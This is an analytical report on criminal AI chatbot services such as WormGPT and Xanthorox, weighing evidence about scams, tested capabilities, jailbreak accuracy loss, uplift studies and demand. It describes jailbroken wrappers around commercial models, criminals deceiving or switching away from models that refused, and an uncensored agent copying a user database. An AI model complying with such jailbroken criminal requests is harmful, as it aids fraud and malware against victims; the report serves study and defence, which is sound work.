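Buyers also look at reviews and endorsements. Trellix, a security company, describes criminal AI services with price tiers, support channels and sometimes customer reviews. Reviews on a seller's own website are weak evidence because the seller can write them. Forum reviews are somewhat better because readers can check what else the reviewer has posted, but a seller can still open extra accounts or ask friends for help. Sophos saw two users who were new to the markets, "CyberThreat" and "VOLTIC", advertise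 access to AI models and quickly receive endorsements, but it doesn't say whether the people endorsing them had bought anything.

A long record is harder to fake. A user called "Snow", who announced a marketplace for stolen company data in March 2026, had posted over 400 times in more than four years and received over 600 positive reactions. Snow therefore had more to lose by cheating people than the seller of Luciferus, who had only 21 posts. But someone who has dealt honestly in stolen data may still be unable to build an AI product, and Sophos had not validated the machine-learning features that Snow advertised.

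Some forums offer arbitration when a deal goes wrong. A buyer posts a complaint, the seller replies, and an administrator or moderator decides who is right. Sophos found such complaints against "ApexDev", the seller of a tool called Apex AI (unrelated to the legitimate product of that name). The complaints all appeared to have been settled, and ApexDev was still trading. This might mean that the seller had put things right, but a reader who saw only the positive feedback would not have known about the complaints.

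Buyers can also use escrow, paying a trusted third party, often the forum itself, which passes the money to the seller once the buyer confirms delivery. Escrow works well for a stolen database, which the seller hands over once, but less well for a chatbot subscription, because the buyer may confirm that the login works on the first day and lose access in the second week. Buyers who pay through a seller's own website, as those of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackhatGPT did, normally have no escrow.

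The third party that holds a buyer's payment can be dishonest too. Trend Micro mentions the "exit scam" of Incognito, an underground marketplace. In an exit scam, the operators shut down a business and keep their customers' money. The operators of a marketplace that holds payments for thousands of deals can steal more than any one chatbot seller can.

Forum reviews, arbitration and escrow don't show buyers which model is answering. A reviewer, arbitrator or escrow agent can confirm that a chatbot wrote a phishing email, and Kriminal's customers could too. Forums therefore offer some protection against sellers who deliver nothing, but very little against those who lie about having their own model.

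### What share of services are scams?

There is no sound estimate of how many of these services are scams. ThreatDown counts "vaporware that takes payment and vanishes" among the main kinds of criminal AI but doesn't say what share of the market it makes up. Rapid7 writes of "many" short-lived or deceptive services. Halcyon's team examined 4,000 entries from 77 Telegram channels, 20 forums and five markets, but neither CSO Online nor Muncaster reports how many of the sellers were scammers.

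Lin and colleagues come closest to measuring the scam rate. They paid for ten services, and three never arrived, a failure rate of 30%. They didn't choose the ten at random, and even a random sample of that size would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. The figure is also from 2023, and it counts only sellers who delivered nothing, so it leaves out services like the one in the Positive Technologies study.

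A typical buyer's risk of being scammed could be higher than the share of services that are fraudulent. WormGPT and FraudGPT were the two most famous names in 2023, and the researchers lost their money on both. If most buyers chose names they had read about in the news, most purchases could have failed even though most services worked. The risk could now be lower than the share of fraudulent services if buyers mainly use services with a free version and pay only after trying them.

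To get a better figure, researchers would have to buy from a random sample of current sellers, through accounts that look like ordinary customers'. They would then give each chatbot the same requests and check a few weeks later whether it still worked. The method is simple, but some of the money would go to people who really do sell tools for crime.

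## What can the working services do?

The malicious chatbots that work can write readable phishing emails and simple malicious programs about as well as the models behind them, and sometimes much worse. Researchers have tested the output of several services, but nobody has measured how much a criminal gains by buying one.

### The nine services from 2023

In autumn 2023, Lin and colleagues ran the broadest test, on the nine services they had obtained. They took their requests from the sellers' advertisements, which often showed a sample request and the chatbot's answer. Of the 31 requests, 21 were for malicious code in Python, C or C++, five for phishing emails and five for phishing websites. They made each request three times, so a service's score for code is based on 63 answers and its scores for emails and websites on only about 15 each.

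For code, the researchers checked whether each answer contained any code and whether that code compiled, meaning that a computer could translate it into a form it can run:

| Service | Backend model | Advertised price | Answers containing code | Answers with code that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5 | $64.98 a month | 78% | 67% |
| DarkGPT | Davinci-003 | $0.78 for 50 messages | 100% | 65% |
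| Evil-GPT | Davinci-003 | $10 once | 100% | 57% |
| WolfGPT | Davinci-002 | $150 once | 89% | 52% |
| CodeGPT | Chosen by the buyer | 10 forum tokens | 52% | 29% |
| BadGPT | GPT-3.5 | $120 a month | 35% | 22% |
| FreedomGPT | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | $10 for 100 messages | 90% | 21% |
| MakerGPT | Chosen by the buyer | 10 forum tokens | 24% | 11% |
| XXXGPT | GPT-3.5 | $90 a month | 14% | 5% |

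Lin and colleagues found no clear link between price and quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and did much worse than Evil-GPT, which charged a one-time fee of $10.

The low scores have at least two causes. XXXGPT rarely supplied code, which suggests that its jailbreak often failed. FreedomGPT nearly always supplied code, but less than a quarter of it compiled, which suggests that its model rarely refuses requests but writes code poorly.

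Even code that compiles may not do what the buyer wanted, because a compiler mainly checks that a program follows the rules of its language. In Python, compiling checks little more than grammar, so a program that relies on a nonexistent function would still pass. The researchers did not run the programs at this stage.

They did upload the compiled code to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with dozens of antivirus products. The products flagged none of EscapeGPT's programs and only one of DarkGPT's. But antivirus products work partly by recognising malware that somebody has already reported, so they may miss newly written code, and a harmless program would pass too. Two security professionals reviewed 30 samples that had compiled and escaped detection, and found that 26 contained malicious functions and four did nothing malicious. The review doesn't show whether the 26 would work on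 a protected computer, where security software also watches what programs do as they run.

### Exploits that didn't work

Lin and colleagues also ran a stricter test using exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a particular flaw in software. Some sellers had advertised that their chatbots could write exploits for specific published flaws, so the researchers chose two of these flaws, both in a call-centre program called VICIdial, and installed a vulnerable version. The nine services produced 50 attempted exploits, of which 22 compiled and none worked.

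Only five of the 22 attempted the right kind of attack. Most of the others printed a description of the flaw or downloaded the web page about it, probably because the models' training data didn't include these flaws. The flaws' catalogue numbers date from 2022, while the data for GPT-3.5 and Davinci-003 ended in 2021. The requests identified each flaw only by a web link, which the models probably couldn't open.

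The services did somewhat better against an easy target. The researchers tested 39 compiled programs, including 17 written for a third flaw, on WebGoat, a deliberately insecure application for teaching security. Seven worked, all from XXXGPT and BadGPT, which had two of the four lowest scores for compiling. A service's compiling score is therefore a poor guide to whether its code would help an attacker.

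### Phishing emails and websites

Emails are easier than code for a language model to write because they don't have to run. Every email WolfGPT wrote was readable, and two-thirds also got past a spam filter, compared with at most 27% for any other service. WolfGPT's emails averaged 67 words, against 196 for the other services, so they contained fewer of the words the filter looks for. A real mail system would also check the sender's address and any links, which the chatbots did not supply.

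To find out whether the messages would fool people, Lin and colleagues recruited 83 adults in the United States through an online work site. Each participant judged nine emails and nine websites, chosen at random from genuine ones, phishing written by the services, and phishing from before the release of GPT-3.5:

| | Recognised as phishing: written by the services | Recognised as phishing: older, human-written | Genuine, but mistaken for phishing |
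|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 78% | 69% | 39% |
| Websites | 73% | 58% | 45% |

The services' phishing was therefore less convincing than the older kind. Participants were unsure about roughly 15% of each type of email, so they fully trusted only about 7% of the services' phishing emails and 16% of the older ones. Even 7% could be profitable for a criminal who sends thousands of emails, but the rate may differ outside the study, because people who know they are taking a phishing test are much more suspicious than people reading their own mail. These participants thought 39% of the genuine emails were phishing.

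The comparison also mixes the quality of the writing with the type of scam. About 77% of the services' emails urgently demanded personal information or money, compared with only 30% of the older emails. Participants often gave these demands as their reason for suspicion. Most of the other older emails invited the reader to get in touch or open an attachment, and a criminal could ask a chatbot for that kind of email instead.

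Phishing websites were harder for most of the 2023 services. All of EscapeGPT's sites worked in a browser, but only about a third of those from the other services did. Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, tested on its own, produced none that worked. Free models have since improved. *PhishGen* (2026) tested four downloadable uncensored models, and 94% to 98% of their answers were valid phishing websites. The sites usually included text that matched the imitated brand, but at most 10% had a matching logo.

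A page that displays properly may still fail to steal anything, so *PhishGen* counted a site as "functional" only if it captured and stored what a visitor typed. Lin and colleagues' browser check didn't cover this.

Lin and colleagues also looked for signs that criminals had used the services' output in real attacks, and found no match. This is weak evidence that criminals weren't using the services. For malware, the researchers searched VirusTotal's records for exact copies, but a chatbot usually writes something slightly different each time, and changing one character prevents a match. For emails, they had only 71 real examples to compare. They had more than 36,000 phishing websites, but another customer's request could easily have produced a page unlike any the researchers had generated.

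### Eleven services in 2025

The most useful comparison with other models comes from Forescout, a network-security company. Between February and April 2025, its researchers gave malicious chatbots, commercial products and downloadable models the same four tasks. In two, the model had to find a known flaw in a short piece of code. In the other two, it had to write a working exploit for a small practice program, and a researcher ran the code and reported any errors back to the model.

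Forescout found 23 malicious services but could test only 11, six of them Telegram bots and five websites. Seven others looked abandoned, although some had sold "lifetime access" for up to $300. The company refused to pay for premium versions for ethical reasons, so its results may not show what paying customers got. The table counts the models that fully solved each task:

| Task | Malicious services (11) | Commercial products (17) | Downloadable models (16) |
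|---|---|---|---|
| Find the easier flaw | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Find the harder flaw | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Write the easier exploit | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Write the harder exploit | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The malicious services did far better than the downloadable models, which Forescout had run in compressed versions. They did about as well as the commercial products on the easier exploit, but none of them solved the harder one. They did better than the commercial products at finding the harder flaw, but probably not because they were more capable, since most of them ran on commercial models. Eight commercial products found a related weakness in the same code but missed the main one, so small differences in the answers had a large effect on the count.

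Many of the services' failures had little to do with the model. Telegram limits messages to 4,096 characters, which made it awkward to send long code. Two bots, one on Gemini and the other on GPT-3.5, treated every message as a new conversation and gave no usable answer to any task they attempted. Several chatbots on FlowGPT lost symbols that the harder exploit needed because the website treated the symbols as formatting. By contrast, WeaponisedGPT, a free service on GPT-4 Turbo with a better interface, produced the easier exploit in two rounds.

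One service, DarkGPT, refused on ethical grounds to write an exploit. Forescout thought the refusal probably came from the commercial model behind it.

Three sellers who wouldn't offer a trial agreed to run one request for Forescout, which chose the harder exploit. A version of WormGPT found the flaw but suggested an attack that couldn't work on that program. The other two answers were incomplete or wrong, even though the sellers were trying to win a customer.

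### Xanthorox, WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT

Later in 2025, researchers tested three of the better-known services, but with only a few requests each and no other model for comparison.

Sancho and colleagues asked Xanthorox for a C++ program that would run hidden attack code while avoiding some common warning signs. They also asked for a tool to disguise JavaScript, the language that runs in web pages. Both answers did what they wanted and included clear comments and setup instructions. The researchers judged that an attacker could use the code as it was or build on it, but they don't report testing it against security software.

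Xanthorox, which had no internet access or apparent specialist training, was much less useful as a source of information. It couldn't research a company or a person, summarise discussions on criminal forums or help with recent vulnerabilities. It had no stolen card numbers or passwords, but it offered to write code to sort the files that two common password-stealing programs produce. Such code might help a criminal who already had stolen data.

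In 2026, Forescout considered buying Xanthorox for a second round of tests. The seller recommended a coding version that cost $8,000 a year, or $2,800 for a one-month trial, and sent demonstration videos. One showed the window of a program that was supposed to hide malware from antivirus software, but not whether the program worked. The seller also pointed to a remote-control program that a customer had supposedly made. Forescout suspected that the customer and the seller were the same person, partly because they wrote similarly. When challenged about performance, the seller conceded that it was unrealistic to expect better results than those of the leading AI companies. Forescout decided not to buy, so it did not test the most expensive version.

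Unit 42 tested WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT in an article published in November 2025, without establishing which model either one used:

| | WormGPT 4 | KawaiiGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | A script to encrypt PDF files on a Windows computer, with an option to send data out | Scripts to run commands on another computer in a network and to steal saved emails |
| Text | A ransom note | A phishing email from a bank and a ransom note |

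Unit 42 calls several of these scripts "functional" and some of them rudimentary, but it doesn't describe running them. KawaiiGPT's script for reaching another computer logs in as a legitimate user, so an attacker would first need that user's login details. WormGPT 4's script could do real damage on a computer the attacker already controlled, but a ransomware gang must also break in, avoid detection and keep the decryption keys safe.

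Both ransom notes used the phrase "military-grade encryption" and gave the victim 72 hours to pay. The similarity suggests that the models were repeating the standard wording of ransom notes, many of which are public. It doesn't show that the two services shared a model.

Unit 42's tests show that both services would answer direct criminal requests, whatever model they were running on. Unit 42 also concludes that such tools let novices carry out attacks that once required expertise. Its tests don't establish this, because no novices took part and it did not compare the answers with what an ordinary chatbot or a search engine would provide.

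### Why a repackaged model can still be dangerous

A wrapper can't improve its backend model's knowledge or reasoning, so the model limits how good the answers can be, unless the seller adds something else, such as web search or a collection of documents.

The 2023 results fit this explanation. FreedomGPT's code compiled 21% of the time, compared with 17% for the same uncensored model tested on its own. Evil-GPT and DarkGPT both used Davinci-003 and scored 57% and 65%, a gap small enough to be chance. EscapeGPT, BadGPT and XXXGPT all used GPT-3.5 but scored 67%, 22% and 5%, which shows that a wrapper can make a model perform far below its ability.

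A service that is only a wrapper around commercial models can still be harmful. Xanthorox's seller lied about having an original model, but the chatbot still wrote usable malicious code. The commercial models behind it were already able to write such code, so the seller only had to get one to comply.

A wrapper can also improve without the seller having to train a model. When a provider releases a better model, the seller can often switch to it by changing the model's name in the software, though the jailbreak may need changing too.

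The available models had improved quickly by Forescout's second round of tests. In 2026, it gave the same four tasks to eight newer models, this time as agents that could run commands. All eight found both flaws, and four wrote the easier exploit without a researcher's guidance. Two of those four, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5, also completed the harder one. A malicious service that used either model could offer much more than the 2025 services did, but to reproduce these results, the seller would have to let the model run commands as well as chat.

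An update can also make a wrapper worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex refused to write either exploit, although an older OpenAI model had completed both in 2025. A seller who switched to the newer model would need a jailbreak that overcame its stricter refusals.

### What a wrapper can lose

Jailbreaks can make a model's answers less accurate as well as more compliant. This is hard to measure with criminal requests, because there is often no agreed correct answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around the problem by making models refuse harmless questions about mathematics and biology, then jailbreaking them and marking the answers. They defined the loss as:

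jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy that is lost when it is jailbroken. If a model normally answers 60 of 100 questions correctly but only 40 when jailbroken, the tax is 20/60, or 33%. Some of the jailbreaks tested barely reduced accuracy, while one reduced accuracy in mathematics by as much as 92%.

Jailbreaks seem to reduce the capabilities of stronger models less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to several Claude models and asked them science questions. The weakest model lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and the strongest lost 7.7%. Accuracy fell more on questions that required reasoning than on those that required only knowledge. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, the average loss was 40%. A strong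 model with a good jailbreak may therefore still explain things to a customer almost as well as before, but be less able to carry out a long attack.

Zhu and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes these models, and they advise developers not to assume that jailbreaks will make a model less capable. Their result is more believable because it doesn't make the company's protections look good.

The provider can also block a request, and the seller may use an old or cheap model to save money. One of the WormGPT bots in Forescout's first test still ran on GPT-3.5 in 2025. A seller could advertise a strong model and supply a weaker one, which Zhang and colleagues suspected some unofficial resellers of doing.

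A low price doesn't always mean an old model. Okta, which makes login and identity software, describes a reseller called Poison Claude that offers Claude models up to Opus 4.8 for 5% to 15% of the official price per token. The reseller says it can do this by buying accounts that come with free credit. A malicious chatbot that used such a reseller could be both cheap and fairly up to date.

### How much do the services help a criminal?

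The tests of emails and code show what a buyer receives, but not how much difference it makes. Researchers call that difference uplift. For a malicious chatbot, it is the gap between what a buyer can do with the service and what the same buyer could do with the best alternative:

uplift = chance of success with the service − chance of success with the best alternative

The alternatives to a malicious chatbot include a search engine, an ordinary chatbot and any of the more than 11,000 uncensored models that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* counted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beginner has a 10% chance of completing an attack with a search engine, 20% with a free uncensored model, 25% with an ordinary chatbot and 28% with a malicious one. A seller could truthfully advertise that the malicious chatbot raises the chance by 18 percentage points over a search engine, but it adds only three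 points over the best alternative, an ordinary chatbot.

The UK government's AI Security Institute measured how much language models help with fraud compared with web search. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a company's chief executive. Each test was a conversation of 12 requests covering the stages of the crime, from planning to avoiding detection. Another model marked the 20,088 answers using rules written with police and fraud experts.

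About two-thirds of the answers were refusals or gave no more information than a basic search would. Only 5.6% contained material that a criminal could use immediately, compared with 22.5% for two open-weight models with their guardrails removed. Basic jailbreaks in the system prompt, which many wrappers rely on, helped less than breaking a crime into innocent-looking questions. A seller with a more effective jailbreak could get more useful answers, and the researchers limit their conclusion to attempts that don't use advanced jailbreaks.

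Mai and colleagues scored text, so their results don't show whether a person would commit the crime more successfully. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues tested this for hacking in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026). In a trial by the research organisation RAND between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks. Half of them, chosen at random, could use leading commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

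The AI made little measurable difference. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without it. On the easiest attack, the AI raised the success rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five points among people with technical experience. Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The AI helped novices most at the beginning, which suggests that it was better at helping them start an attack than at helping them finish one.

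Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. A malicious chatbot that never refused could have saved them some time. The trial didn't include one, so it can't show how much difference this would have made.

The RAND result was soon out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running models available in April 2026. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking. The test included no novices, and nobody was defending the targets. Even so, it is now harder for a malicious chatbot to provide much uplift, because an ordinary commercial product could already solve challenges that nearly all the human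 participants had failed.

Real criminals may gain less than these tests suggest. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime communities, found that until the end of 2025, low-skilled people got little from using AI to write code and were better served by ready-made scripts. AI coding became widespread in these communities in 2026, but the study found that only people who were already skilled used it effectively.

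None of these studies tested a malicious chatbot, so the uplift from services such as Xanthorox and WormGPT 4 remains unmeasured. Forescout's 2025 results are a rough substitute, though they compare products rather than people. They suggest that a criminal in 2025 might have gained something by choosing a malicious service over a free downloadable model, but little or nothing by choosing it over an ordinary chatbot. A year later, Kimi K2.5, a free downloadable model, could complete all of Forescout's tasks. It is far too large for a normal home computer, so a malicious service could still save a beginner the trouble of finding somewhere to run it.

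## How large is the demand, and do criminals depend on these services?

Plenty of criminals are curious about malicious chatbots, but most sales figures suggest that a service has tens or hundreds of paying customers. Criminals can also get similar help elsewhere. In the best-documented cases of AI-assisted crime, the criminals used ordinary commercial models or uncensored ones, and there is no public evidence that any of these crimes required a malicious chatbot.

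### From an advert to a crime

Reports on this market often confuse adverts, mentions, sales and criminal use. An advert shows that somebody hopes to sell a chatbot, while a mention may come from somebody asking whether it is a scam. A sale shows that somebody paid, but only evidence from a crime, such as the records on a criminal's computer, can show that the chatbot helped to commit it.

Coverage of DIG AI, a free chatbot on the anonymity network Tor, mixed these up within months of the chatbot's launch. The security company Resecurity first noticed it on 29 September 2025. Help Net Security's *DIG AI* (2025) reports Resecurity's findings that the chatbot answered questions about explosives, drugs and fraud, and wrote malicious scripts for attacking websites. Some coding tasks took three to five minutes, which suggested the operator had little computing power.

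Resecurity also reported a "notable increase" in criminals using DIG AI, but gave no number of users. Its evidence of demand was mostly advertising, including banners on underground markets. The only usage figure comes from the operator, who boasted of about 10,000 requests in the first 24 hours, according to Red Hot Cyber. If each visitor sent ten requests, that would be 1,000 visitors, some of them probably researchers or just curious.

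*DIG AI Darknet Tool Fuels Surge in Criminal AI-Driven Activities* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, presents this evidence as "a surge in global criminal activity". Resecurity's tests show what DIG AI could write, but not how many crimes it contributed to.

The operator said that DIG AI was based on "ChatGPT Turbo" and that it ran on their own infrastructure without outside cloud services. At least one of these claims is probably false, because OpenAI has not released its Turbo models for download.

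Even less is known about MessiahGPT, which Trellix found advertised on BreachForums (*Weaponized AI*, 2026). It offers 50 free queries without registration, then charges from $8 a month in cryptocurrency. The seller claims to have trained the model from scratch on material including dark-web archives. Trellix says outsiders can't verify the technical claims, yet it calls MessiahGPT "purpose-built" and says it is not a jailbroken commercial model. Trellix reports no customer numbers and no tests to support this description.

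Trellix also argues that DarkGPT must earn enough to justify its promotion, because its adverts keep reappearing on Telegram. But reposting an advert there costs almost nothing, so a seller with few customers could keep doing it.

### Counting mentions

KELA's *2025 AI Threat Report* (2025) recorded three times as many mentions of malicious AI tools in 2024 as in 2023, a 200% increase. It counted names including WormGPT, WolfGPT, DarkGPT and FraudGPT. SiliconANGLE's *Malicious AI tool mentions surge 200% across dark web channels in 2024* (2025) repeats the percentage but doesn't give the number of posts, so the rise could have been from 100 to 300 or from 100,000 to 300,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Dark Web Mentions of Malicious AI Tools Spike 200%* puts the increase at 219%, possibly because that figure covers "tools and tactics".

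The comparison with 2023 also exaggerates the growth. Most of these tools first appeared in the summer of 2023, so that year had only about six months of discussion. If forum users had mentioned the tools 100 times a month from July 2023 to the end of 2024, the yearly total would have risen from 600 to 1,200, an increase of 100% with no growth in the monthly rate. A 200% increase would require an average of 150 mentions a month in 2024, which is only 50% more than the 2023 rate.

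Resecurity's report on DIG AI gives a similar figure, a rise of over 200% in "mentions and use" in 2024–2025. If the figure came from KELA, the word "use" is an addition, because KELA counted only mentions.

Halcyon found a much steeper rise, from 38 posts in December 2025 to 1,486 in February 2026, or about 39 times as many. The count includes more than malicious chatbots. According to Muncaster, the tools in Halcyon's research fell into four groups: criminal language models, deepfake tools for identity fraud, AI-assisted malware and call centres, and jailbroken or stolen commercial AI services. The last group made up most of the offerings.

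Automated advertising could also explain much of the rise. Flashpoint, another threat-intelligence company, describes heavy spamming of such adverts on messaging platforms. Two bots each posting an advert every hour would have produced 1,344 posts in February, almost the whole increase. Muncaster doesn't report whether Halcyon removed duplicates.

Flashpoint found criminal AI toolkits in more than 22 million posts in the first half of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That averages about 3.7 million a month, roughly 2,500 times Halcyon's February figure, so the two companies must be counting very different things.

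Researchers who check what the posts are about count far fewer. In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) searched underground forums for malicious uses of AI and found 12,707 discussion threads, of which they kept 163, or 1.3%. A purely automated count might have included all the threads they rejected, such as those about pornographic images, supposed AI systems for investing in cryptocurrency, and long lists of free AI tools.

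Counts of mentions can also miss real use. Flashpoint believes that many criminals now run models on private infrastructure, where outsiders can't easily see them. Mentions could therefore fall while use rises.

### WormGPT's takings

Payment records are better evidence of demand than mentions, because buyers had to give up money. Lin and colleagues found two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used, and traced 84 incoming payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023. They put the total at $28,325, or nearly $16,000 a month. But their dollar figures don't fit the number of coins they list:

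| | Payments | Coins received | Published value | Implied price of one coin | Implied average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 27 | 0.2414 | $26,783 | About $110,900 | $992 |
| Ether | 57 | 2.4116 | $1,542 | About $639 | $27 |

Bitcoin traded at roughly $25,000 to $30,000 that summer, nowhere near $110,900. An average ether payment of $27 would also be less than half of even the lowest reported monthly price, €60. The two published values look like the prices of one whole bitcoin and one whole ether. The researchers probably added those prices together without first multiplying them by the number of coins. Doing so gives:

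0.2414 × $26,783 + 2.4116 × $1,542 ≈ $10,200

The average payment is then about $121, which fits the advertised prices much better. Sancho and Ciancaglini report prices of €100 a month or €550 a year, and Lin and colleagues list €109 a month. WormGPT's recorded income was therefore probably about $5,700 a month, roughly a third of the published figure. The total is also too small to include more than one sale of the €5,000 private installation.

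The 84 payments represent at most 84 purchases through these addresses in those eight weeks, and fewer customers if anyone renewed a subscription. The seller's claim of about 200 customers could still be true, because he had started selling three weeks before the first recorded payment and may have used other addresses.

The payments don't show that buyers received anything. The last one arrived five weeks after WormGPT's makers closed the service. Lin and colleagues paid and got nothing, and their payment may be one of the 84 payments counted here.

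### How many people use the services?

Other services have published or leaked figures, but they don't all count the same thing:

| Service | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, 2023 | At most 84 purchases in eight weeks | Payment records |
| Xanthorox, 2025 | At least 13 subscriptions | Scientific American's reporting |
| Unnamed service built on a Mistral model, 2026 | About 200 paying customers among more than 4,000 registered users | The Positive Technologies study |
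| A website using the WormGPT name, 2026 | More than 19,000 users | An alleged leak of its database |
| Kriminal, 2026 | More than 2,300 "active users" | Its own advertising |

The WormGPT website's 19,000 users are the main evidence that a service might have thousands of customers. But many of them could have used only a free version. If one in 20 paid, as users did at the service in the Positive Technologies study, WormGPT would have had about 950 paying customers.

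Kriminal's operators could have made up the figures they advertise, but even these are surprisingly small. ThreatDown copied them from the site's homepage, where the operators also claimed that users had sent more than 18,400 messages. That is eight messages per user, while the cheapest paid plan allows about 200 a month. At ten cents each, all 18,400 messages would have cost customers $1,840. The operators could have earned more from unused subscriptions and from extras such as reports on named people. If they exaggerated the figures, real use was even lower.

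Several sellers together have more than 1,000 users, at prices from $30 a month, according to a Group-IB estimate reported in Briefly's news summary *For the price of Netflix, crooks can rent AI crime ops*. The summary doesn't explain how Group-IB, a security company, counted the users.

Free services seem to attract far more use. The 73 malicious projects that Lin and colleagues found on FlowGPT averaged 10,603 recorded uses each, or about 774,000 in total. A sample of 100 popular ordinary projects on the same site averaged 3,846. The researchers see this as a sign of alarming misuse, but they had no records of what people asked. Like the downloads of uncensored models, the figures show strong demand for chatbots with fewer limits, but not necessarily for help with crime.

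### What criminals tell each other

The 163 conversations that Dupont and colleagues kept give a better idea of what criminals think of these services. They date from January to July 2025 and contain 2,264 messages by 1,661 people on 21 forums, which range from sites open to beginners to invitation-only communities.

The researchers sorted the content of the conversations into themes. Misuse of ordinary AI products, such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, made up 24.4% of the coded content, and discussion of particular criminal AI products made up 16.4%. Adding related subjects, such as offers to build custom tools, brings the criminal market's share to 22.8%, so forum users discussed the criminal market about as often as misuse of ordinary products.

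ChatGPT came up in 32 conversations, more than any criminal product. WormGPT came up in 13 and FraudGPT in nine. The researchers found 27 criminal products, but 21 appeared only once or twice.

Worries and objections made up 17.6% of the coded content, and half of that was doubt that AI was very useful. Some forum users complained that AI-written code was full of mistakes. When somebody advertised a service called Nytheon AI, another user asked which model it was based on and what data its makers had used, and compared the advert to a press release for vaporware.

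Nearly two years after WormGPT closed, another user warned others that FraudGPT, MalGPT and WormGPT were scams, and said that the original WormGPT had only passed requests to ChatGPT with a jailbreak. That contradicts the seller, who said it used GPT-J.

Experienced users also worried about being logged. They generally assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the police, but they didn't trust the criminal services either. Some suspected that these services were police traps or let the seller steal from customers. One person pointed out that the seller of an AI calling tool could receive every password that a customer's scam collected. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, which reports on the same study, also mentions concerns about hidden data collection. Sellers of malicious chatbots promise privacy, so this distrust weakens one of their main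 advantages over ordinary chatbots.

Dupont and colleagues conclude that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025. But security researchers and police officers pose as criminals on these forums, so some of the messages probably came from them. Criminals may also keep their best methods to themselves. The study left out discussions of sexual images, which came mainly from low-level forums, so it may understate how much beginners were using AI.

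Forum research from 2026 suggests that criminals' interest in AI has grown, but not mainly in branded criminal chatbots. Sophos reported that more people had been advertising since January for specialists who could put AI to criminal use. Other forum users feared that AI would take away paid work such as writing malware. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, some established forum members were sceptical, while others speculated about what such models could do. Sophos had not checked many of the claims in these posts, and some of the posts were advertising.

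*What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, by the security company ReliaQuest, found that forum users were discussing criminal brands less often and were mostly trying to misuse existing models. Many still wanted the leading commercial models for difficult work. But more were turning to uncensored open-weight models, which are less capable but run privately and refuse less. ReliaQuest gives no counts, so this is its analysts' impression of the forums they read.

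Some criminals also seem willing to pay more for a genuine commercial model than for a criminal brand. AI companies offer accounts with fewer restrictions to approved security professionals. ReliaQuest found a seller who advertised such accounts for $140 and gradually raised the price to $600, citing high demand. Another user claimed to have paid $500 for one. By comparison, a copycat WormGPT cost $15 or $50 a month. ReliaQuest couldn't fully verify the offers, and an asking price doesn't prove that anyone paid it.

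### Attacks with ordinary models

Criminals who use AI coding assistants often leave a record of their requests on their computers. Cisco Talos collected many of these records, along with other files, from people using tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. This material shows what the AI contributed in much more detail than forum posts. Three cases involve people with different needs and levels of skill.

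One person wanted a tool for denial-of-service attacks, which use many hijacked devices to flood a target with traffic. They seemed to know little about programming and misled the model about their purpose. The model wrote the basic tool, then objected more and more strongly as the real purpose became clear. By then, the person appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model supplied most of the technical skill, though Cisco Talos doesn't report an attack on a particular victim.

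A more experienced French-speaking criminal used AI to build a system for stealing passwords and access keys from websites with a known flaw. The target list contained 9,180 addresses, and Cisco Talos recovered files with data from 54 targets. The AI helped turn public research into a largely automated process, but the criminal already knew how to run the servers and organise the stolen data. Cisco Talos recovered the instructions and the finished software but no conversations with the AI, so it isn't clear exactly how much the AI wrote.

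Refusals mattered more to a Spanish-speaking criminal who was attacking cryptocurrency apps inside Telegram. After a model with guardrails refused to help, they switched to an uncensored one. The criminal first guided it through testing some of the apps for weaknesses, then let it work through a list of targets by itself. In at least one case, the AI carried out an attack, copying a database of more than 1,300 users and preparing a withdrawal transaction. Cisco Talos doesn't name the uncensored model or say where it came from. It may have come from a malicious service or been one of the thousands available as free downloads.

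Other reports describe attackers using commercial models directly. Google says that in late 2025 attackers used AI to research targets, deceive people and develop malware faster. Dupont and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 account of Chinese state-backed hackers who used AI to monitor and attack their targets, but were hampered when the AI made things up. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, describes relatively unskilled attackers who used leading models to find weaknesses and build tools for an attack.

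These cases show that criminals can work without malicious chatbots, but they don't show how many do. Coding assistants leave a kind of record on the user's computer that a Telegram chatbot would not. An AI company can see misuse of its own models, but a criminal who reaches them through a reseller may appear only as part of the reseller's traffic. Investigators are therefore more likely to find criminals who use ordinary products directly.

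### Who would miss these services?

One view is that skilled criminals have little use for this market because they can mislead a commercial model, buy a stolen account or run an uncensored model themselves. The cases from Cisco Talos and the discussions that ReliaQuest read support this view. The Gentlemen ransomware group also used ordinary and freely available models, according to its leaked chats.

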